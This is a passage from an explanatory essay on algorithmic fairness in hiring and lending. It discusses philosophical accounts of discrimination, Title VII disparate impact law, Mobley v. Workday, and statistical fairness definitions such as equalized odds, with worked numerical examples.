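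Eidelson objects to selection by accurate prediction because it preserves what he calls patterned inequality, in which disadvantage follows a visible trait such as race. Such a pattern encourages people to use race as a guide to ability, and people who expect this treatment have less reason to invest in skills. The pattern also concentrates hardship among people who live near and depend on one another. These harms would be just as bad if the pattern had arisen innocently, so his objection does not depend on tracing anyone's disadvantage to a past wrong.

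The two accounts sometimes recommend different things. A minimum height for prison guards excludes many women. Eidelson can object to it, but Hellman's argument doesn't apply, because the women aren't shorter as a result of any wrong done to them. And if a bank relaxed its criteria to lend to more Black applicants, many of whom then lost their homes, the pattern could get worse, in which case Eidelson would prefer the stricter criteria. But his account doesn't give Aliyah or Darnell a personal complaint. On his view, the law protects them because helping them improves the pattern, which many victims of discrimination would find an odd description of what they are owed.

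### Testing evidence against a juster world

Eidelson's prisoner loses out because of a trait that would matter even in a society without child abuse. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, build a test on a similar idea. They compare two systems for deciding where to send police. The first uses past crime data to predict where crime will occur. The second uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area.

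If minority neighbourhoods have more violent crime, both systems will send more officers there, and more innocent residents will face stops, searches and force. Loi and colleagues still expect people to find the cameras less unfair. Error rates don't fully explain this reaction, because the predictive system would still seem worse if the police demanded stronger evidence from it to make both systems' false alarm rates equal. Hellman's argument doesn't explain it either. Loi and colleagues think it applies to both systems, because under either one, residents already harmed by segregation and poor schools bear the extra policing.

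The difference, they argue, lies in why each kind of evidence is informative. Their test has four steps:

1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Decide whether this mechanism is part of a structural injustice, meaning social processes, such as segregation, that systematically hold back whole groups.
3. If it is, imagine a nearby world without the unjust mechanism, and ask whether the evidence would still indicate the outcome.
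4. If it would, the evidence passes. Otherwise it fails.

Loi and colleagues argue that redlining led to segregation, which led to neglected neighbourhoods, underfunded schools and scarce jobs. These concentrated poverty, which in turn led to crime. Without redlining and segregation, they think, crime would be spread more evenly, and past crime locations would poorly predict future ones. The crime data therefore fail the test, even if every recorded crime took place. Camera footage passes because a camera would record a person at the scene in any society.

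Crime data can also pass the test, depending on what causes the pattern they record. Pickpockets work in busy stations because crowds are distracting, and they would do so in a just city. A run of burglaries on one block over several nights is acceptable evidence for the same reason. The test keeps each person's race the same and removes the surrounding injustice, whereas counterfactual fairness compares a prediction with the one the person would have received had their race been different.

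### Three patients and one scarce drug

Loi and colleagues then consider an algorithm that gives a scarce drug to the patients most likely to benefit. One patient has a genetic variant that makes the drug less effective. This evidence passes the test, since the variant would have the same effect in a just society.

Another patient has type 2 diabetes, which also weakens the drug. Diabetes is more common in marginalised communities, partly because of unjust differences in access to healthy food and preventive care. The evidence still passes, because diabetes weakens the drug whatever caused it. A third patient has a low income and unstable housing, which predict poor results because such patients find it hard to attend follow-up appointments or store medicines. This evidence fails, because these facts would no longer predict poor results if patients had equal access to care.

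Loi and colleagues accept that refusing the drug compounds injustice for both the diabetic patient and the poor one. They treat the two differently because a hospital can help the poor patient with transport or housing until the drug works as well for that patient as for anyone else. Such help will not change how the drug works in the diabetic patient's body.

Many job applicants resemble the diabetic patient. Aliyah lacks skills that the job requires and would require even in a just society, so the employer's evidence passes. The test therefore allows an employer to use the trait that Hellman thinks it should hesitate to use. But the medical reasoning doesn't transfer completely, because an employer can often teach a missing skill. That makes Aliyah more like the patient who needs help with transport.

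The engineering firm's work records are harder to judge. Women still do most of the childcare and the firm offers no flexible hours, which may be why an unbroken work history predicts that an employee will stay. That connection would weaken in a society that shared care fairly, so the evidence would fail the test. But the connection may instead exist because some people like to change jobs often, and then the evidence would pass. The classifier's scores would be the same either way, so the firm would have to ask people why they left to find out which explanation is right.

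### What the test permits, and how anyone could know the answer

Evidence that fails the test can still be used. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution in using it punitively, that is, to impose burdens or sanctions such as extra patrols. For supportive uses, failing the test is a reason to rely on the evidence. If injustice has given some communities a higher risk of diabetes, a health service has more reason to use that information when it offers places on a prevention programme. A city with a map of high-crime streets could use it to install better lighting or pay for mediation. Evidence that passes the test can be used either way. A blood alcohol test, for example, can lead to a driving ban or to counselling.

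The engineering firm could likewise use its forecast to support people, by offering flexible hours to those it expects to lose. Its hiring decisions divide less clearly into support and burden, because when two people want one job, using a score to support the first burdens the second. Who should bear that burden is a further question.

One objection is that nobody can know what a world without structural injustice would be like. Redlining and segregation have shaped American cities so deeply that any account of crime or credit without them is speculative. Loi and colleagues accept this limit but deny that it defeats the test. They reply that every judgement about what would have happened is uncertain, and that the test needs only reasonable confidence based on evidence and causal theory. Eyewitnesses would still notice people running from a crime in a just society, but Loi and colleagues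 think a postcode would probably no longer predict who repays a loan.

They also consider a more radical version, which holds that injustice affects everything, so imagining it away would change all of society and leave nothing to compare. They answer that many mechanisms work independently of injustice, such as the optics of a camera or the way a drug acts on the body.

These replies are convincing for cameras and drugs. They are less convincing for hiring and lending models, which rely mostly on social facts. The reasoning in the postcode example seems hasty, because rich and poor people might live apart even in a society that had never segregated by race, and postcode would then still help predict repayment. The test allows only a yes or a no, but a feature of this kind would probably lose only some of its predictive value.

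## The disparate impact test applied to a classifier

A court applying Title VII's disparate impact doctrine to the engineering firm's classifier would consider how its decisions differ between men and women now, and how well it serves the employer. The court would not need to know why more women than men have gaps in their work records, although Hellman's argument and Loi and colleagues' test both depend on that history.

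A rejected woman would gain little by claiming disparate treatment, because the firm doesn't explicitly use sex, having deleted that column, and nobody there set out to hire fewer women. It makes no difference if managers know that the work record excludes more women. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a case about the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, the Supreme Court defined discriminatory purpose as choosing a policy at least partly because of its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. Courts generally treat intent under Title VII the same way. Disparate treatment would cover masking, if a plaintiff could prove it, and a program like the one at St George's, which marked applicants down for their race.

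An employer can usually avoid explicit disparate treatment by deleting the protected trait, but doing so changes little when other features encode it. Gillis and Spiess (2019), in *Big Data and Discrimination*, simulated mortgage pricing using applications made in Boston in 1990. They estimated default rates from other information because the records did not show who later defaulted. In the simulation, restricting the algorithm's inputs sometimes did little to narrow the price gaps between groups and sometimes widened them.

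### From Griggs to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Disparate impact doctrine comes from a case about Duke Power, a power company in North Carolina. Until Title VII took effect in July 1965, the company employed Black workers only in its lowest-paid department. It required a high school diploma for its better jobs, and on the day the law took effect it added written tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, who had gone to segregated, inferior schools.

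The lower courts found that the company had not intended to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for the Black employees anyway. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and white employees who had never met the requirements were working satisfactorily. The Court held that good intentions do not excuse hiring procedures that act as "built-in headwinds" for a group. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, would confine the doctrine to cases where discriminatory intent is likely. It notes that the lower courts' finding was controversial because the company had rigidly segregated its jobs.

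In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its tests with a study that compared workers' test scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Court found the study inadequate because nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had applied, and because the study covered experienced white workers, although the mill gave the tests to new applicants, many of whom were not white. These were objections to a bad label and a skewed sample, made almost forty years before Barocas and Selbst posted their draft. The Court also held that even after an employer had justified a test, plaintiffs could win by showing that another method would serve the employer without a similar racial effect.

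*Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) made these cases harder for plaintiffs to win. At an Alaskan salmon cannery, most cannery workers were nonwhite and most workers in other jobs were white. The Court held that this imbalance did not by itself prove disparate impact and that the plaintiffs had to identify the specific practice that caused it. The employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the plaintiffs then had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate.

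Congress reversed that second ruling in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and kept the requirement to identify a specific practice. The Act also wrote disparate impact into Title VII itself. A case that goes to trial now has three steps:

1. The plaintiff must prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
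3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that an alternative practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The Act does not define "job related" or "business necessity".

### Measuring the disparity

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rough test for the first step. Under this four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The engineering firm's classifier accepts 60% of men and 20% of women, so its ratio is 20/60, or 0.33. It would have to accept 48% of women to reach 0.8.

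The ratio takes no account of how many people applied. An employer that hires 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women also has a ratio of 0.67, but if each applicant had an even chance, a gap at least that large would appear by luck about half the time. With 100 of each, the same rates would produce a gap of 20 hires, and a gap at least that large would appear by luck less than 1% of the time. If an employer accepts 60% of 10,000 men and 57% of 10,000 women, luck is a very unlikely explanation, but the ratio is 0.95, well above the 0.8 threshold. The Guidelines therefore let agencies find adverse impact when the ratio is above the threshold, or decline to find it when the ratio is below. Courts often rely on tests of statistical significance as well.

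Michael Feldman and colleagues turned the four-fifths rule into a formal definition in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). A classifier has disparate impact by this definition if

P(accepted | woman) / P(accepted | man) ≤ 0.8.

They then linked the rule to redundant encoding. The classifier's decisions can be used to guess each applicant's sex, by guessing that every accepted applicant is a man and every rejected one a woman. If *m* and *w* are the acceptance rates of men and women, the guesses are wrong for a share *w* of the women and 1 − *m* of the men, so the average of the two error rates is (*w* + 1 − *m*)/2. If the classifier fails the rule, *m* is at least 1.25*w*, so the average error is at most 1/2 − *w*/8, which is better than the 1/2 expected from random guessing.

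This result also works in reverse. Suppose an employer wants to accept 40% of women, which puts the limit at 0.45. If no method can guess sex from the applicants' features with an average error of 0.45 or less, then no classifier that uses only those features and accepts 40% of women can fail the rule. An analyst can therefore check the data before anyone trains a model. Feldman and colleagues also proposed altering the features so that they can't be used to guess the group. But their definition covers only the first of the three legal steps, so an employer whose classifier scores 0.33 could still win the case. Gillis and Spiess object that the definition leaves out the most significant parts of discrimination law.

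A plaintiff must also identify the practice that causes the gap. The 1991 Act allows a plaintiff to treat a decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. Many learned models seem to fit that description, so a plaintiff may not need to find the responsible feature among hundreds. An employer cannot avoid liability for one stage by correcting the numbers at a later one. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test that Black candidates failed more often, then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones. The Supreme Court held that the final promotion rates were no defence to a claim by those who had failed the test. A firm that uses a classifier to choose whom to interview is in a similar position.

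### Why validation is easy for a predictive model

The engineering firm must now justify its classifier, starting with the outcome it predicts. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst point out that an employer can lose at this step, before anyone examines the model, if the trait it wants has too little to do with the job. Their example is an employer who rejects a candidate because an advertisement suggesting a criminal record appeared next to a search for the candidate's name, although a criminal record would not matter in the job. Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reports that the EEOC has since voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with a criminal history.

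The engineering firm could probably defend its interest in staff who stay two years, because replacing engineers is expensive. It would then have to show that the classifier predicts who will stay that long. Courts disagree about how predictive a selection method must be. Some require a "manifest relationship" with the job, while others require a significant correlation with performance. Barocas and Selbst told the Commission that under either standard a predictive test "need not be perfect".

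Employers traditionally had to do some work to provide this evidence. A company that bought a general aptitude test could check and find that the scores were unrelated to performance. A classifier is built by searching for correlations with the target variable, so its developers normally have evidence of a correlation before anyone uses it. If the engineering firm's past employees resemble its applicants, the correlation between an unbroken work record and staying two years is 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

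A far weaker model could also pass. The usual threshold is significance at the 0.05 level, which means that a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship. For a correlation *r* in *n* cases, statisticians compute

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²),

and in a large sample the result is significant if *t* is above about 1.96. With 10,000 cases and a correlation of 0.02, *t* is 2.00, so the model passes.

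A correlation of 0.02 is almost useless for choosing an individual. If a classifier accepted 5,000 of 10,000 past employees, and 2,550 of them had stayed two years compared with 2,450 of the 5,000 it rejected, the correlation would be 0.02. An employer using it would turn away half its applicants to raise the share who stay from 50% to 51%. This correlation is statistically significant with 10,000 cases, but with 100 it would have to be about 0.20. A company with a lot of data can therefore validate a model that a small company could not.

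Statistical significance also doesn't measure the quality of the labels, and the predictions of a model trained on unfair ratings will correlate strongly with those ratings. Barocas and Selbst concluded that a court would have little reason to reject such a model unless someone could show what had gone wrong inside it.

### What else the Uniform Guidelines require

The Guidelines require more than statistical significance. They call for close review of a procedure that has a large adverse impact and is supported only by a low correlation found in a large study, as with the model whose correlation is 0.02. In general, a procedure is more likely to be acceptable under the Guidelines if the correlation is stronger and the aspects of the job it covers are more important.

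They also cover labels. Because supervisors can be biased, employers should develop rating methods carefully and check every measure of performance for anything that would unfairly change a group's scores. The sales company would struggle to meet this requirement if its supervisors had underrated women. It would have a better chance if the women had sold less because they had worse territories, since the ratings would then be an accurate record of sales. Barocas and Selbst mention a similar case, in which a hostile workplace makes people perform worse and an honest assessment records the result.

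An employer normally has to analyse a job before deciding how to measure success in it, but the Guidelines allow measures such as length of service, production rate, errors and absence without a full analysis if the employer can show that they matter to the business. This helps the engineering firm, which uses length of service, although childcare duties can affect how long women stay.

Under other provisions, the people in a validation study should, as far as possible, be representative of the candidates in the relevant labour market. Where it is technically feasible, employers with enough data should also investigate whether a group gets lower scores without performing correspondingly worse. As part of the validation study, an employer should look for alternative methods and, when two are about equally valid, use the one with less adverse impact.

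A court that enforced all of this would catch several of the faults that Barocas and Selbst describe. But the Guidelines do not bind courts, and some judges have accepted methods that nobody had validated because common sense suggested a connection with the job. Barocas and Selbst suggest that this reliance on common sense could occasionally help plaintiffs, because the correlations in a learned model often make no intuitive sense.

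The EEOC may soon rescind the Guidelines. They were still in force in June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel advised the agency that its validation rules are unlawful. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, apparently these. Without them, employers would still have to meet the statutory requirement of job-relatedness, but courts would have less detailed guidance on what counts as proof.

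### Kim's reading of the statute

The law professor Pauline Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, agrees that existing doctrine fits learned models badly but thinks Title VII itself can do more. She explains that courts developed the doctrine for tests meant to measure an ability, so a judge could ask whether the test measured that ability and whether the job required it. A learned model often isn't based on a theory of ability. It may connect someone's behaviour on social media with later job performance without anyone knowing why. Kim calls it "tautological" to ask whether such a model is "job related" in the sense of correlated with the job.

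Kim wants courts to ask what the correlation means. A causal relationship gives an employer a more reliable basis for predicting how new people will behave than a correlation that comes from errors in the records or an unrepresentative sample. Similarly, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

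Kim relies on the wording of Title VII, which forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify" employees or applicants in ways that tend to deprive people of opportunities because of race, sex or another protected trait. A hiring model classifies applicants in the ordinary sense of the word. Kim uses the term "classification bias" for classification schemes that worsen inequality or disadvantage based on protected traits, and argues that the statute prohibits it directly. On this view, courts need not treat a model the way they would treat an aptitude test from the 1960s.

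The proposal is most useful against models that are wrong. A model that learned from an unrepresentative sample could be challenged even if it passed a significance test. The engineering firm's classifier would be harder to challenge. A gap in someone's work record may not cause her to leave, but the childcare behind the gap might, and the firm could say that the record reliably indicates a real cause. The statute also requires that the deprivation happen "because of" a protected trait, and a court that reads this phrase as referring to motive would reject Kim's interpretation when nobody meant to discriminate.

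### Searching for a less discriminatory model

If the engineering firm validates its classifier, the plaintiffs must offer an alternative. Barocas and Selbst expected this step to be difficult too. The obvious alternative is a repaired model, but the plaintiffs may not be able to identify the fault, and a court can hardly find that an employer refused an alternative nobody could describe. Many employers also buy their software and cannot change it. Barocas and Selbst thought that only a strict version of business necessity, under which a test must be a true minimum requirement for the job, would reliably stop faulty models, but that this version would "all but halt" the use of data mining.

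Later work is more hopeful, because a developer usually has several good models to choose from. Training involves decisions such as which features to include and how complicated the rule can be, and some algorithms start from random settings. Changing any of these can produce a model that is equally accurate overall but rejects different people. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), which Barocas and Kim wrote with Emily Black and others, argues that companies should therefore have a duty to search for a model with less disparate impact before deploying one. A company can do this more easily than a plaintiff because it has the data and is already comparing models.

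Suppose the engineering firm adds a short practical test and trains a second classifier on the results. Both classifiers accept 400 of the 1,000 applicants, 320 of whom would stay.

| Classifier | Men accepted (of 500) | Women accepted (of 500) | Ratio of women's rate to men's | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work record | 300 | 100 | 0.33 | 740 |
| Practical test | 240 | 160 | 0.67 | 740 |

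The second classifier still fails the four-fifths rule, but the plaintiffs only have to show that it reduces the disparity. The firm could not use accuracy to justify refusing to adopt it, but might be able to use cost. In *Wards Cove*, the Court treated cost as relevant to whether an alternative is equally effective, and the Office of Legal Counsel relies on that passage. However, the 1991 Act requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether a firm may reject an alternative test because it is expensive.

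The search works only because both classifiers make mistakes. A perfect forecast would still have a ratio of 0.67, because more of the men would stay, so the plaintiffs could establish a disparity. The firm would then show a perfect correlation, and any other selection of applicants would be less accurate. The firm would win even if an unjust division of childcare or discrimination by earlier employers fully explained why fewer women stay. None of the three steps requires a court to consider the cause of a disparity.

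The plaintiffs could still attack the target variable by arguing that the firm does not need people to stay two years. They could also point to the firm's working conditions. Barocas and Selbst note that training or a more family-friendly workplace could change how long people stay, and so undermine the model's predictions. Flexible hours might make work gaps a poor guide to who leaves. But the plaintiffs would need to show that offering flexible hours would meet the firm's needs as an alternative to the hiring practice, and they would have no past data from a workplace that offered them.

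### What lenders do

Lenders offer the best evidence of whether companies will search for fairer models. American lenders have used statistical scoring for decades under laws that forbid discrimination in credit. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues, including Barocas, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how lenders test their models.

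Every interviewee at a lender covered by these laws described a dedicated fair lending team. The lenders typically sort their models by risk and give more scrutiny to those that directly affect customers. Staff then review each model's features. They remove protected traits and look for close proxies, and many also check whether each feature is "intuitively related to credit worthiness", as one vendor put it. Some lenders keep lists of green, yellow and red features and ban the red ones. This review partly addresses Kim's question about what a correlation means, since a feature can predict repayment and still fail it.

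The riskiest models, such as those used to decide who gets a loan or at what price, also go through a disparate impact review. Lenders vary widely in how they measure disparities and how hard they look for a less discriminatory model. They also have to weigh this work against business goals, without being sure what the law allows.

Black and colleagues conclude that supervision has been the main reason lenders do this work. Financial regulators can inspect a bank's lending even if nobody has complained. The EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints, and an applicant rejected by a classifier may never suspect discrimination. A disparate impact rule without inspections may therefore have much less effect on employers.

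The study's interviews provide evidence of what lenders do, but they do not measure how far testing reduced disparities. The researchers also recruited people partly through their own professional networks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of the regulators, has since removed disparate impact liability from its main regulation on credit discrimination. Black and colleagues add that this does not settle whether the underlying statute forbids disparate impact, and that courts have consistently found that it does.

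### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case to test disparate impact law on hiring software began in 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday. Many large employers use Workday's software to screen applicants. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer turned him down, often within minutes.

Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that Mobley is suing Workday as an "agent" of the employers who used its tools, although Workday itself neither employed him nor declined to hire him. In July 2024 the federal court in San Francisco refused to dismiss the case. Barocas and Selbst identified a problem with purchased software, which an employer may be unable to change. Its maker can change it, so a plaintiff who can sue the maker has a better chance of showing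 that someone refused to adopt an alternative.

The EEOC supported Mobley when Workday tried to end the case. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the agency relied on its own guidance about AI and adverse impact, which it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, but private plaintiffs can still bring such claims.

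On 16 May 2025 the court in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* conditionally allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. Four such applicants had already filed statements that they had each submitted hundreds of applications through Workday's system and received almost nothing but rejections. Others had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. The number of people affected could be very large. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites court filings stating that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's software during the relevant period.

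These age claims fall under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which gives employers an easier defence than Title VII does. An employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. A ruling on these claims would therefore not settle how courts should apply business necessity to a classifier.

In the latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed most of the disputed claims to continue. Because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters, she rejected its argument that California's discrimination law did not cover out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

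Lin also allowed a claim to proceed under the Americans with Disabilities Act that Workday's software flags applicants based on signs of disability, including gaps in employment history. The engineering firm's classifier also uses employment gaps. Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its technology uses only job qualifications. Lin did not decide whether employment gaps are a qualification or a proxy for disability, or whether Workday's tools disadvantage any of these groups.

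## Fairness definitions based on present qualification, and where they fall short

A court can uphold the engineering firm's classifier without asking why more men than women have an unbroken work record. The best-known fairness definitions in computer science don't take the reason into account either. They compare groups among people with the same recorded outcome, such as men and women who stayed two years, and assume the record is correct. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the usual audit: someone chooses one definition, calculates a single figure from test data and compares it with a fixed threshold. The result can depend heavily on the definition chosen.

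### The definitions in symbols and words

Write *Y* for the label, as before, *G* for a person's group, and *Ŷ* for the classifier's decision, which is 1 if it accepts the person. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, whatever the labels say:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

Equal opportunity makes the same comparison only among people with a positive label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

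Each side is a group's true positive rate, the share of its qualified members whom the classifier accepts. Equalized odds keeps this requirement and adds one for people with a negative label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).

Here each side is a false positive rate, the share of a group's unqualified members whom the classifier accepts.

Calibration concerns scores instead of decisions. If *R* is the score, then for every value *r*,

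P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = B) = r.

Among applicants who score 0.8, for example, 80% of the men and 80% of the women should turn out to be qualified.

The engineering firm's classifier is calibrated, since each score matches the share of people with that score who stay, among both men and women. But it fails equal opportunity, because it accepts 240 of the 300 men who would stay (80%) and 80 of the 200 women who would stay (40%). Under equal opportunity, a woman who would stay can therefore object that she is half as likely to be accepted as a man who would stay.

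### The case for conditioning on the outcome

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity as replacements for demographic parity, which they thought had serious flaws. A company could satisfy demographic parity by choosing qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it chose the same percentage of each group. This could happen without bad intent if the company had little data on one of the groups. Demographic parity also rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups' base rates differ.

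Hardt and colleagues write that a perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome", and their definitions always allow one. The engineering firm's perfect forecast accepts 60% of the men and 40% of the women. It satisfies equalized odds because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero for both sexes. It would satisfy equalized odds even if an unfair division of childcare explained why fewer women stay.

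"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" defends equal opportunity partly on the basis of incentives. A model often recognises qualified people less well in a small or poorly documented group, and without a fairness rule the members of that group bear the consequences of its mistakes. Equal opportunity shifts that burden to the company, which has to accept less accurate predictions until it finds features that work for everyone.

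The rule does not guarantee that more women get jobs, though. The engineering firm could raise the women's true positive rate to 80% by also accepting about two-thirds of the women with gaps in their records, or it could lower the men's rate to 40% by randomly turning away half of the men with unbroken records. With the second option, the firm would hire no additional women, but slightly more of its decisions would be correct, 650 out of 1,000 compared with 633.

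Hardt and colleagues showed how to adjust a finished model without retraining it. For equal opportunity, a separate cutoff for each group is enough. Equalized odds usually needs two cutoffs per group, with a random draw for people who score between them. They tried this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a hypothetical lender that makes money only if at least 82% of borrowers do not default. With one cutoff for everybody, Black people were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian people, among those who would not have defaulted.

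| Rule for setting cutoffs | Share of the highest possible profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The profits are only illustrative, because the researchers counted a default on any account, which is much more common than a default on a new loan. They also warn that the target variable may itself be biased, and that meeting their definitions does not prove that a classifier is fair.

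### One set of records, two histories

An invented example shows why that warning matters. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and a classifier treats people with the same label alike.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled qualified | 500 | 250 |
| Accepted, of those labelled qualified | 400 (80%) | 200 (80%) |
| Accepted, of the rest | 50 (10%) | 75 (10%) |
| Accepted in total | 450 (45%) | 275 (27.5%) |

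The classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly. Its selection rates have a ratio of 0.61, well below the four-fifths threshold.

Suppose biased assessors labelled applicants by reviewing their earlier work. B really had 500 qualified applicants, as many as A, but the assessors labelled half of them unqualified. If selection depends only on the label, those 250 have the same 10% chance of acceptance as anyone else labelled unqualified. The classifier then accepts 200 of the 250 whom the assessors recognised as qualified and 25 of the 250 whom they missed. That is 225 out of 500, or 45% of B's qualified applicants, compared with 80% of A's.

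Dropping the assumption changes the figure, but the classifier still fails. It accepts only 275 people from B, so even if all of them were really qualified, it would accept only 55% of B's qualified applicants.

Now suppose that the assessors were fair, and that B has only 250 qualified applicants because its members went to worse-funded schools, as Aliyah did in Hellman's example. The labels are accurate. The classifier accepts 80% of the qualified people in each group, and it satisfies equalized odds. The injustice lowered B's base rate before anyone applied, and equalized odds takes base rates as given.

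Either history would produce every number in the table, as with the sales company's ratings. So would a mixture of the two. For example, if B had 350 qualified applicants and the assessors missed 100 of them, the classifier would accept 60% of the 350. Choosing between these explanations requires either evidence from outside the data, such as a work test that examiners mark without knowing anyone's group, or an assumption about how the records relate to real merit.

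Hardt and colleagues prove a similar limit for their own definitions, even where the labels are true. They compare two imaginary cases. In one, the most accurate score combines a person's financial activity with something like the language spoken at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it reveals the person's group. In the other, the most accurate score uses wealth alone, which directly affects whether people repay. Using language looks like profiling, while using wealth may not. But they choose numbers that make the labels, groups and scores statistically identical in both cases, so any test based only on those three things must give the same result for both scores, as equalized odds does by rejecting both.

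### When the errors are random

Biased labels do less damage to equal opportunity if the assessors' mistakes are random within each group. Suppose again that they missed half of B's 500 qualified applicants, but at random. A classifier that relied on relevant features might accept 80% of the really qualified applicants and 10% of the really unqualified ones in both groups. It would satisfy equal opportunity on the biased labels too, because the 250 applicants the assessors recognised are a random sample of the 500, and it would accept about 80% of them as well.

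But it would fail equalized odds. Of the 750 people in B with negative labels, it would accept 250: 200 qualified people whom the assessors missed and 50 unqualified people. Its false positive rate against the labels would be 33% in B and 10% in A. An auditor who insisted on equalized odds would therefore reject a classifier that treats equally qualified people equally and approve the one that misses more than half of B's qualified applicants.

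Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that the groups are in fact equally qualified, that the best classifier makes errors at the same rate in each, and that biased assessors mislabel B's qualified members at random. Training for the fewest errors on such labels can produce a model that rejects everyone in B. Equal opportunity prevents this, because the model would then have to reject everyone in A as well, which would make it much less accurate. If B makes up no more than a third of the population and the best classifier errs on fewer than a quarter of people, training with the equal opportunity constraint recovers that classifier even when assessors mislabel most of B's qualified members. Demographic parity and equalized odds do not recover it when the labels are wrong.

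The assumption of randomness is hard to satisfy. Assessors who undervalue a group may be especially harsh on members who have certain accents, attended certain colleges or took career breaks, and a model can learn those patterns.

### Unfairness that survives the adjustment

A file can also have correct labels for everyone in it but leave out people it should include. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) examine what happens when a company applies Hardt and colleagues' adjustment to such a file.

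In a simple example with invented numbers, 100 men and 100 women would repay a loan, and each group's credit scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A bank used to lend to men who scored above 20 and women who scored above 60, so its files contain 80 men and 40 women who repaid. The bank now sets new cutoffs of 36 for men and 68 for women, which accept 80% of the good borrowers of each sex in its files. This satisfies equal opportunity in the files, but among everyone who would repay, the bank accepts 64 men and only 32 women, because women needed higher scores than men to get into the files.

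Kallus and Zhou call this "disparate benefit of the doubt". They prove that under certain conditions the adjusted classifier will disadvantage the same group that the earlier decisions did. In their simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the adjustment always set a higher cutoff for the disadvantaged group than the full data would have justified.

They also studied records of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people in the street. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon, then adjusted it so that it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group in the stop records. Next they reweighted the data to match the city's population by race and police precinct. The estimated share of innocent people targeted was still 11% for white non-Hispanic people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic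 people.

These estimates assume that, within a precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resembled other residents in every other recorded way. That seems unlikely if officers responded at all to how people behaved. But the general problem does not depend on the exact percentages.

A lender can reweight its data more reliably if it has kept the applications it refused, because they describe the people missing from its repayment records. It still has to assume that nothing outside its files influenced both who got a loan and who repaid. Police have no record of the people they did not stop, which is why Kallus and Zhou needed census data.

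Filling in the missing labels by estimation can create another error. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the size of it for a decision maker who sees true outcomes only for the people it accepts:

measured true positive rate = real true positive rate × (real positives / recorded positives).

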